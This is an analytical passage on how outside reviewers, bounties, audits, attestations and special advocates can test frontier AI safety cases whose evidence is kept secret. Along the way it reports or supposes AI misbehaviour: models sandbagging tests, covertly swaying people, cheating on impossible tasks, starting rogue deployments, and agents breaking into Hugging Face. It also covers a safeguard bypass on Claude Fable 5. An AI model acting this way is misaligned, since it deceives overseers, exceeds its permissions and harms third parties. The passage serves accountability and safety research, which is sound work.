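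The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. These incidents show that one change can get past ordinary controls and do great damage without any stealth, so DeepMind needed more than an analogy to support its argument. Neither shows that a saboteur would succeed, because both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

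The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails. The first is that DeepMind's tests were too narrow and could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. The second is that human oversight may be weaker than DeepMind assumed, since a model can produce more work than people can check. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The third is that, besides testing the product, the company must show that it controls updates, protects its testing software from tampering and will maintain oversight under commercial pressure.

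Reviewers, particularly the more experienced ones, noticed many of these problems on a first reading, before the structured analysis began. A fairly quick outside reading can therefore be worthwhile, and it may be the first independent check an argument gets. Feakins and colleagues report that none of the work they cite on alignment safety cases had been formally peer reviewed.

### What they could not assess

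The reviewers expected DeepMind to have a log of possible hazards, numerical targets for reducing risk and an estimate of the remaining risk. They found none of these in the published material and could not tell whether DeepMind had withheld them or never produced them. They also didn't know who would oversee the model, how quickly those people could intervene or how they would shut it down.

It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a release decision, which may be too strict if it was only research. Their review shows that the published argument does not establish its conclusion, but unpublished evidence might fill some of the gaps, so the review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

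### Applying the method to misuse

An argument about scheming is safer to publish than one about misuse. DeepMind released its stealth and awareness tests for anyone to use, but a developer could not safely publish a red team's successful attacks on a biological-weapons filter. The table applies the reviewers' questions to a misuse safety case.

| What the reviewers questioned | Equivalent in a misuse case | Can outsiders question it if the sensitive parts are secret? |
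|---|---|---|
| The meaning of "severe harm" | The kinds of harm covered and the tolerable risk | Yes, since publishing these barely helps attackers |
| Which system the claim covers | The versions and platforms the safeguards protect | Mostly, though details could reveal the weakest platform |
| Whether harm requires stealth and awareness | Whether a weapon maker needs weeks of help from the model | Only in general terms if the routes to harm are secret |
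| Whether the tests measure the right abilities | Whether the red team's requests resemble real misuse | Hardly at all without the requests |
| Whether human oversight works | Whether monitoring and repairs work | In part: response times, but not what triggers an alarm |

The reviewers recommend that developers publish the argument's structure, assumptions, limitations and thresholds, and at least some of the evidence. They accept that some details may have to stay confidential, such as how monitors work, security settings and proprietary tests. If developers withhold evidence, they should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions. Reviewers should get more access when the release decision is more critical.

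Anthropic disclosed that its appendix 7.7 exists but not what role it plays in the argument. It handled the threat models it withheld in 2025 better, because it explained the assumption they supported.

The reviewers also want developers to identify the weakest parts of their own arguments. In a safety case about misuse, this could show attackers what to target, but a developer can usually identify the weakest inference without revealing which filter is weakest. For example, a developer could write "We are least sure that attackers need prolonged help," which would direct critics to that assumption without helping attackers much.

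The reviewers acknowledge that public criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases at all. They found many faults in the safety case DeepMind published, but they could not have criticised the argument of a company that published nothing.

Customers have much the same problem as the public. A company that builds a product on a frontier model could use the developer's safety case for the model as part of its own product's safety case. But developers do not currently make such cases available, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

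### Testing the product

Outsiders can test a safeguard without seeing the annex. Suppose a developer claims that attempts to evade its filters succeed at most 5% of the time, and independent testers succeed in ten of 100 attempts. If the true rate were 5%, testers would succeed at least ten times in only about 3% of such tests, so the result casts doubt on the claim. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence in the claim's favor. At a 5% success rate, 20 attempts in a row would all fail 36% of the time, and 20 failures by unskilled testers would be even weaker evidence.

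The developer might reply that the testers were more skilled than the people its claim covers, that the answers they got were harmless, or that it has since changed the filters. Outsiders can judge these replies only if the developer has published which people, which kinds of answers and which version of the system its claim covers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks, and researchers at Amazon found a way past some of them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

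Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the bypass. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also said it sets its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and argued that the bypass reached only into that margin.

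If this is right, Amazon had shown that the filters sometimes failed, but not that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Outsiders needed to know what the filters were for to tell the difference. After restoring access, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the filters should block, such as ransomware and sabotage of power systems, and what they should not, such as ordinary debugging. Testers can now point to cases where the filters fail to meet a stated aim.

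Fable 5 should refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. This boundary is awkward to test because a tester has to run the same task on those models too, and the boundary moves as they improve.

Anthropic also drafted a scale for rating the severity of techniques that bypass safeguards against cyberattacks. It considers how far a technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could obtain it. A technique scores zero on the last factor if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This rule makes sense for deciding which repair is most urgent, but it would be a poor way to judge a safeguard's strength because someone else may discover the same technique.

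Outsiders who test a product can check only part of a misuse case. They can see that a request got an answer, but not whether the request alerted the developer's staff, how soon staff would have closed the account, or whether a novice could have used the answer to hurt anyone. They also cannot test versions that only employees use.

Hidden restrictions can make test results harder to interpret, since a weak answer may reflect either a restriction or a lack of ability. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic withdrew covert limits on the model's capabilities the day after its release because AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Their complaint changed the product without anyone having to publish a safety case.

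### Bounties under non-disclosure agreements

Developers also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. In July 2026, OpenAI made its own biological bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies choose participants from applicants and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements.

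A participant who defeats a developer's safeguards can show the developer but usually can't tell anyone else, so the public might never hear of the failure. Under Anthropic's terms, participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. The confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

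Developers have good reason to keep an unfixed jailbreak secret, and sometimes a fixed one, since it may still work on another company's model. But these agreements also cover facts much less useful to attackers, such as how many people tried, how long they spent and how many succeeded. A developer citing its bounty as evidence of safety should publish those figures after each round. An unclaimed $50,000 reward is mildly reassuring if 200 capable people spent months trying to win it, but it is very weak evidence if five people tried for a weekend.

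People the companies don't select have fewer options. OpenAI's general safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although after the dispute Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. *FLARE-AI* (2026) contrasts the young and limited AI programmes with conventional software security, where thousands of organisations accept reports of flaws. It calls for a standard disclosure process that all AI companies could use.

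### Incident records and insiders

Records of real harm can contradict a safety case in a way that no test can, but a clean record proves little about rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer claims that its model will cause at most 0.05 harmful events a year, or one every 20 years. An event in the first year would be strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of one at the claimed rate is only 5%. But even if the true rate were five times the claimed rate, there would be a 47% chance of no events in three years. Investigators might also struggle to show that the model contributed to an attack.

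Smaller failures are more common, so outsiders can learn from them sooner. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most about 73 days a year. A research group could monitor public forums and count the days when one was available. It would also have to check that each technique worked on dangerous requests, but the questions Anthropic uses for this in its bounty are confidential.

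Outsiders can also compare a developer's records with its promises, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI, but many records of failures exist only inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "safe harbor" rules that could make companies more willing to share them. Under these rules, a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, promptly discloses it and corrects it can receive immunity or a reduced penalty, except in serious or bad-faith cases.

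An employee who has read the secret annex can contradict claims that nobody else outside the review process can check. For example, a whistleblower could reveal that the red team had two days instead of the two months the developer implied.

However, outsiders can't treat the absence of whistleblowers as evidence that a safety case is sound. The Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA apparently never told the agency about the ten-second simulator test. Employees also can't report problems that nobody at the company has noticed, such as the filters missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms before Anthropic noticed they were missing.

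### What developers owe the people at risk

Some critics would object to a secret safety case even if its conclusion were correct. A developer that releases a powerful model exposes people to a risk they did not choose, including people who will never use the model. The critics argue that the developer owes these people reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, and that if they cannot examine the reasons, the developer is just asking them to trust it. Political philosophers discuss similar demands as "public justification".

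This objection is strongest when it concerns how much risk to tolerate. A developer may have good reason to hide technical facts, such as how often testers evade a filter. But whether one catastrophe every 20 years is acceptable is a question of values, and attackers gain nothing from reading the answer. DeepMind has written that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but is "the purview of society", according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Yet DeepMind did not specify a threshold, so the public had no figure to accept or reject. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a threshold, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its argument covers.

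Choosing the safety margin for Fable 5's filters is also partly a question of values. A wider margin stops more attackers but frustrates more people doing legitimate work, including those who defend computer systems. Anthropic explained this trade-off publicly without revealing how its filters recognise a dangerous request.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that elected governments and regulators may examine the evidence on everyone's behalf. Citizens don't read the security plans of nuclear power stations, and few think this makes the stations illegitimate. But this works only if officials can see the evidence, understand it and act on it, and the public can hold them to account. California's AI law gives officials no routine right to the unredacted documents, so the reply fails there. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives full reports from developers that signed its code of practice.

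In the Fable 5 dispute, the government saw evidence and acted on it, but the public could hardly judge whether it acted well. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped establish bug bounties, said she was the only outside expert to have read the report behind the export controls, and that it did not describe a jailbreak. Techzine reported that she and more than 100 other security specialists asked the government to reverse its decision. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used the same technique, but it was unclear what evidence they had, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. Anthropic disputed the suggestion, and Amazon said it does not share details of such discussions with governments.

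The government lifted the controls after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the public deserved an explanation of why the government had restricted the model. Officials may have had a good reason, since they had to act quickly on incomplete information.

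National governments also answer only to their own voters, but a misused model can harm people anywhere. The US government decided which American organisations could regain access to Mythos 5 for defensive work, and The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether the EU would join the programme.

Critics can demand too much disclosure. If developers had to publish every reason in full, they would reveal remaining weaknesses, which could increase the danger to the people who are owed the explanation. Someone at risk could reasonably agree to keep a filter's settings secret if a competent, independent person had checked them. She would not have the same reason to let the developer hide the risk threshold, the outline of the argument or who checked it. Few people would read what was published, but the rest could rely on those who did.

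Representatives can therefore examine secret facts on the public's behalf, but they should decide publicly how much risk is tolerable. California's legislature has only partly done this, because it defined what counts as a catastrophe but left each developer to decide what probability of one is tolerable.

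## Can an independent reviewer's word replace publication?

People who can't see a restricted annex may still be able to rely on someone who has read it. An attestation is a signed statement in which an independent party confirms that it has examined evidence and reports what it found. In the invented case of a developer that tolerates one harmful event every 20 years, readers needed a reviewer to confirm that attackers evade the safeguards at most 5% of the time and that nothing in the annex contradicts the published figures. How far readers should believe an attestation depends on what the reviewer saw and whether an unfavourable finding would have reached the public.

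### Certificates and audit reports

Governments and companies have bought security products on this basis for decades. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, a vendor writes a "security target" listing the threats its product should resist, the protections it offers and the conditions it needs. A licensed laboratory checks the product against that document and, at the higher levels of evaluation, reads the design and source code. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The public gets the certificate, a short report and the security target, from which the vendor may remove proprietary details.

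The certificate covers only whether the product meets its own security target under the stated conditions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned one in 2002 against a target that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users. The certificate may have been accurate, but buyers could learn little from it about the security of a computer connected to the internet.

The vendor normally chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has a reason to be lenient. Even a careful laboratory can miss a flaw. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a code library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Certified chips had used the library for about five years, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on some 760,000 identity cards. Infineon had not published its method of generating keys, and the researchers found the flaw by studying the keys. Cryptographers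 might have found it sooner if they could have read the method.

American accountants audit cloud providers and other service companies under a scheme called SOC (System and Organization Controls). A SOC 2 report describes the company's security controls. The fuller version, Type 2, also covers how the controls worked over several months, how the auditor tested each one and which tests failed. The company shows it to customers, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. A SOC 3 report is public and gives the auditor's overall opinion without the individual tests. An auditor can be satisfied overall even if some tests failed, so someone who reads only the SOC 3 report may never learn of those failures.

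The company pays for the audit and decides which of its systems to include. Audits with a similar structure have missed basic failings. DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose certificates let browsers check a website's identity, passed its audits before an intruder used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates in 2011. Investigators then found unpatched software, a weak administrator password and no antivirus protection on the servers they examined.

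An AI developer could publish something like a SOC 3 report about its misuse safeguards. The report should also state how many tests failed and how serious the failures were, because a critic would want to ask about those defeaters.

### METR reads the unredacted text

The research group METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions.

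METR judged the redactions by four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the stated reasons.
3. Balance: whether the redactions weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions "intellectual property protection". METR found these labels appropriate, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons". METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons", which suggests that the passage also concerned how Anthropic protects its own operations. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some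 downside for Anthropic and would not much improve the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

METR had first used these criteria in October 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) did find some material redactions. They concerned how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the details but recommended summarising them. The final report then told readers that Anthropic had shared with METR an estimate of the increase in computing and some details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed, though readers still couldn't check the estimate.

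Anthropic's private answers also changed METR's view of the 2026 report. METR had raised a significant concern that Anthropic's training tasks might reward models for seeking power. It downgraded this to a minor issue after Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks. The scan had failed on 4% of them, but Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those. METR dropped another objection after learning why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. It dropped a third when Anthropic said the model generally does reason openly about cheating on an impossible task.

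In one answer, Anthropic said that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered faults.

Readers of the review learn that these objections existed and that private information answered them. They mostly can't see that information, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

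Anthropic also revised its report during the review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR published a review of each version and recommends the earlier one because it describes the report as Anthropic first submitted it (METR, 2026). A developer that published only the final review would hide how many problems its own staff had missed.

METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included the facts it shared only in private. This was a bigger limitation in METR's review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. That section had no marked redactions for METR to assess, but METR found that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey. Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

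METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it based this on other evidence, such as its own tests, and called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this" (METR, 2026). A reviewer can therefore endorse a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, and an attestation should make clear which of the two the reviewer is confirming. If a developer reported only that METR agreed with its conclusion, the statement would be true, but readers would probably assume that METR had also accepted the argument.

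### When the secret is a weakness in a safeguard

METR reviewed arguments about misalignment, in which the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Most of what Anthropic redacted was commercial information that barely affected the conclusions. But in a misuse safety case, the developer would withhold evasion rates and remaining weaknesses, and the conclusion may depend entirely on these. The reviewer could not then assure readers that the redactions were unimportant, so readers would be relying on the reviewer for the conclusion itself.

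METR could publish each objection with its subject and severity, but a review of misuse safeguards with that much detail would itself be sensitive. If it reported a significant problem with monitoring on one partner's platform, attackers would know which platform to target. The reviewer could instead publish the number of unresolved objections, their severity and the public claims they affect. From "one significant objection to the claim that evasion stays below 5%", for example, a customer would know to be cautious, but an attacker would learn little of use.

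METR also had evidence that did not come from Anthropic. It had tested the model itself, and it said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without an incident are weaker evidence against misuse, because building a weapon may take months and the builder will try to hide it. A reviewer of a misuse case should therefore use the annex to attack the safeguards. This requires red-teamers and biologists as well as specialists in model behaviour.

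### When Anthropic must have a review

In Section 3.6 of the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it will work toward regular outside review of its Risk Reports, but it requires review only when two conditions are both met.

The report must cover a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that the redactions remove information a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". This is close to a material redaction. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets these two conditions. The trust, whose members have no financial stake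 in Anthropic, can also request a review when the conditions don't apply.

The first condition fits misuse poorly. A model might be able to help a novice make a biological weapon long before it could automate AI research. Anthropic could then redact nearly all the evidence about its safeguards without triggering a mandatory review.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund criticised the narrow conditions when Anthropic introduced them in February. They observed that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's defence is that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. Williams and Freund replied that committing to work with such organisations would help create them. Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires by inviting METR to review reports on models that it did not consider highly capable.

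In a mandatory review, at least one outside reviewer must see each section of the Risk Report, with only the redactions needed to obey the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers apply the same four criteria to the redactions. They must keep secrets such as a model's size and design, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

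The policy also lets Anthropic divide a report among reviewers with different expertise. A biologist may be the best judge of the routes to a weapon, and a security specialist the best judge of the filters, but both could miss a contradiction between their sections. Two FAA offices had a similar problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. At least one reviewer should therefore read the whole argument.

### Four companies that could leave silently

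METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down.

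No company had the right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could approve or withhold its own private information, and could leave the project silently before approving any of it. Readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions.

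METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions, including how hard it argued over redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

A silent exit can make a favourable review less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one safety case in five has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer finds such a flaw 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean review, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to

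(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%

Now suppose the developer can try three independent reviewers and publish only a clean result. A flawed case will get at least one clean review 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), so the chance of a flaw after a published clean review is 14%. The chance is also about 14% with a single reviewer who keeps quiet about half the flaws they find to protect their relationship with the developer. Readers can allow for unpublished reviews if developers announce every review before it begins, but a reviewer's silence is harder to detect.

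Readers also need to know how thorough the review was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four assurance levels, ranging from audits of limited duration to continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require deeper access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements about itself. METR's review of Opus 4.6 would probably rank fairly low, since METR took many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

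### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said this was still the case on 5 October, and one said that Anthropic's position had begun to shift by the 8th.

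Reuters also reported the companies' replies. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It said it redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

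The companies had reason to worry, because evaluators who work inside a developer learn things that would be valuable to its competitors, and might later work for one. The two sides discussed having employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Either measure could weaken a review, because staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one company has nothing to compare it with. To judge the risk, a reviewer may need the information that the developer most wants to protect.

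More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that evaluators have, at minimum, control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

A report on an attack that summer shows how a company can influence a review without a veto. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

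The investigators said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that they had drafted and redacted with one risk in mind, which was that other developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. There was also a problem of volume. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

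### The terms that reviewers got

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

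OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies. It also uses details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Reviewer | Subject | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
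|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 Risk Report | Narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Whether models covertly undermine oversight | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
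| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the task closest to reviewing a misuse safety case, but it has weaker publication rights than METR. METR's terms already allow narrow redactions of dangerous material, which is the reason Anthropic might give for SecureBio's weaker rights. A right to approve the whole review also lets Anthropic suppress criticism that wouldn't help an attacker. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

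METR's terms would not entirely suit a misuse review either. Evidence of attempted misuse is mostly in customers' conversations, which METR can't see. A reviewer could instead choose searches for Anthropic's staff to run, or read samples with names removed, but would then have to trust the staff to run the searches and select the samples honestly.

OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, and largely don't examine protections against customer misuse. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The terms he quoted allow Apollo to publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain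 how that limits its conclusions.

Apollo's right to describe the limits of its own work lets readers discount a conclusion if they know what the reviewer could not examine. The right is less useful against problems that no one mentions to the reviewer. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that employees reveal a reviewer's blind spots. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that an employee not on the approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That requirement may well deter an employee with bad news from approaching Apollo.

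OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics said these terms fell well short of that. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Zvi reports that three former OpenAI safety researchers thought the new structure made it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. They are in a dispute with the company, but they had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew how access worked in practice.

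### What a cryptographic proof could attest

Some facts about a secret document can be checked without trusting a reviewer. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash of its annex, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. If the reviewer's attestation includes the fingerprint, a court can later check whether the developer has produced the same document the reviewer read. A zero-knowledge proof could similarly show that a test score came from a model with a particular fingerprint.

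Such a proof would not reveal whether the developer had run ten tests and submitted the best result. Registering each test before running it would make such selection easier to detect. Customers would also need evidence that the tested model and filters are the ones answering their requests.

### Reviews that developers cannot decline

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026, lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The accord is one page long, is not legally enforceable and does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI presented its November programme as supporting its commitments under the accord, so a developer can apparently choose its own assessors, decide what access they get and count the result as compliance.

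A developer covered by the Illinois law will not be able to quietly withdraw from its annual audit. But the audit checks compliance with the act, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak safety framework could pass, just as a product can meet an undemanding security target. An attestation therefore does not establish that the safeguards work.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring a judgement about the model itself. Developers that sign it must have qualified outside evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developers cannot find suitable evaluators. The second exception matters because few groups have the skills to test safeguards against biological misuse, and conflict-of-interest rules will exclude some of them.

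State authorities can also investigate without a company's invitation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations. In a civil case, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other and ask a judge to settle disputes about secrecy, so the state may obtain internal records that OpenAI's chosen assessors cannot.

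## Can someone be appointed to argue against evidence the public cannot see?

A reviewer such as METR weighs a safety argument and reports whether it holds, whereas an appointed opponent would look for the strongest case against it. British courts have used such opponents, called special advocates, since the late 1990s in cases where the government wants to rely on secret evidence. They are security-cleared lawyers who challenge the evidence on behalf of someone who is not allowed to see it.

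### Why an opponent differs from a reviewer

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently written a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had endorsed the work without reading the reports. Most of those involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway.

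A reviewer who shares an assumption like that can approve a bad argument in good faith. An opponent has to produce objections, and could hardly have found any here without reading the reports and asking about the open hazards. Opponents also have less reason to be tactful than METR, which needs good relations with developers.

The drawback of appointing an opponent is that their report is deliberately one-sided. All of their objections to a safety case may have good answers, so someone else has to hear both sides and decide.

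### How British special advocates work

Under an older rule, public interest immunity, British courts exclude secret evidence from a case altogether, so neither side can use it. In a closed material procedure, the judge considers the evidence without showing it to the other side. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended this procedure to ordinary civil claims, including claims that British officials were complicit in torture abroad. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, reviewed the act's first five years in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). A case goes through these steps:

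1. A minister or one of the parties asks a senior court to allow the procedure. The judge must be satisfied that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. A government law officer, in England the Attorney General, appoints one or two special advocates. Until they receive the secret material, they can talk freely with the excluded person and that person's ordinary lawyers.
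3. The government gives the secret ("closed") material to the judge and the advocates. From then on, the advocates generally need the court's permission to communicate with the excluded person, and the government can object to the wording of a message. The person can still write to them.
4. The advocates argue that some of the material isn't really sensitive, or that the government could safely summarise it. The two sides agree on much of this, and the judge decides the rest.
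5. At a closed hearing, the advocates make submissions, cross-examine witnesses and can call evidence of their own.
6. The judge writes an open judgment, and puts any reasoning that must stay secret in a closed one. The advocates can argue for moving passages into the open version.

If there are two advocates, one sometimes reads the closed material first while the other keeps talking to the excluded person. The two can't discuss the material during that time.

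If the judge refuses permission to withhold a document, the government can still keep it secret but may not rely on it. If the document would have helped the other side, the judge can also order the government to drop or concede a point. Ouseley knew of no case in which the government had withheld a document after such a refusal.

### The right to a gist

A person who knows nothing about the accusations can't tell an advocate what is wrong with them. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial, the European Court of Human Rights held that a special advocate could be useful only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. For example, a man accused of attending a particular training camp between certain dates might be able to offer an alibi without learning who had informed on him. The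 court found that four of the detainees had been told too little.

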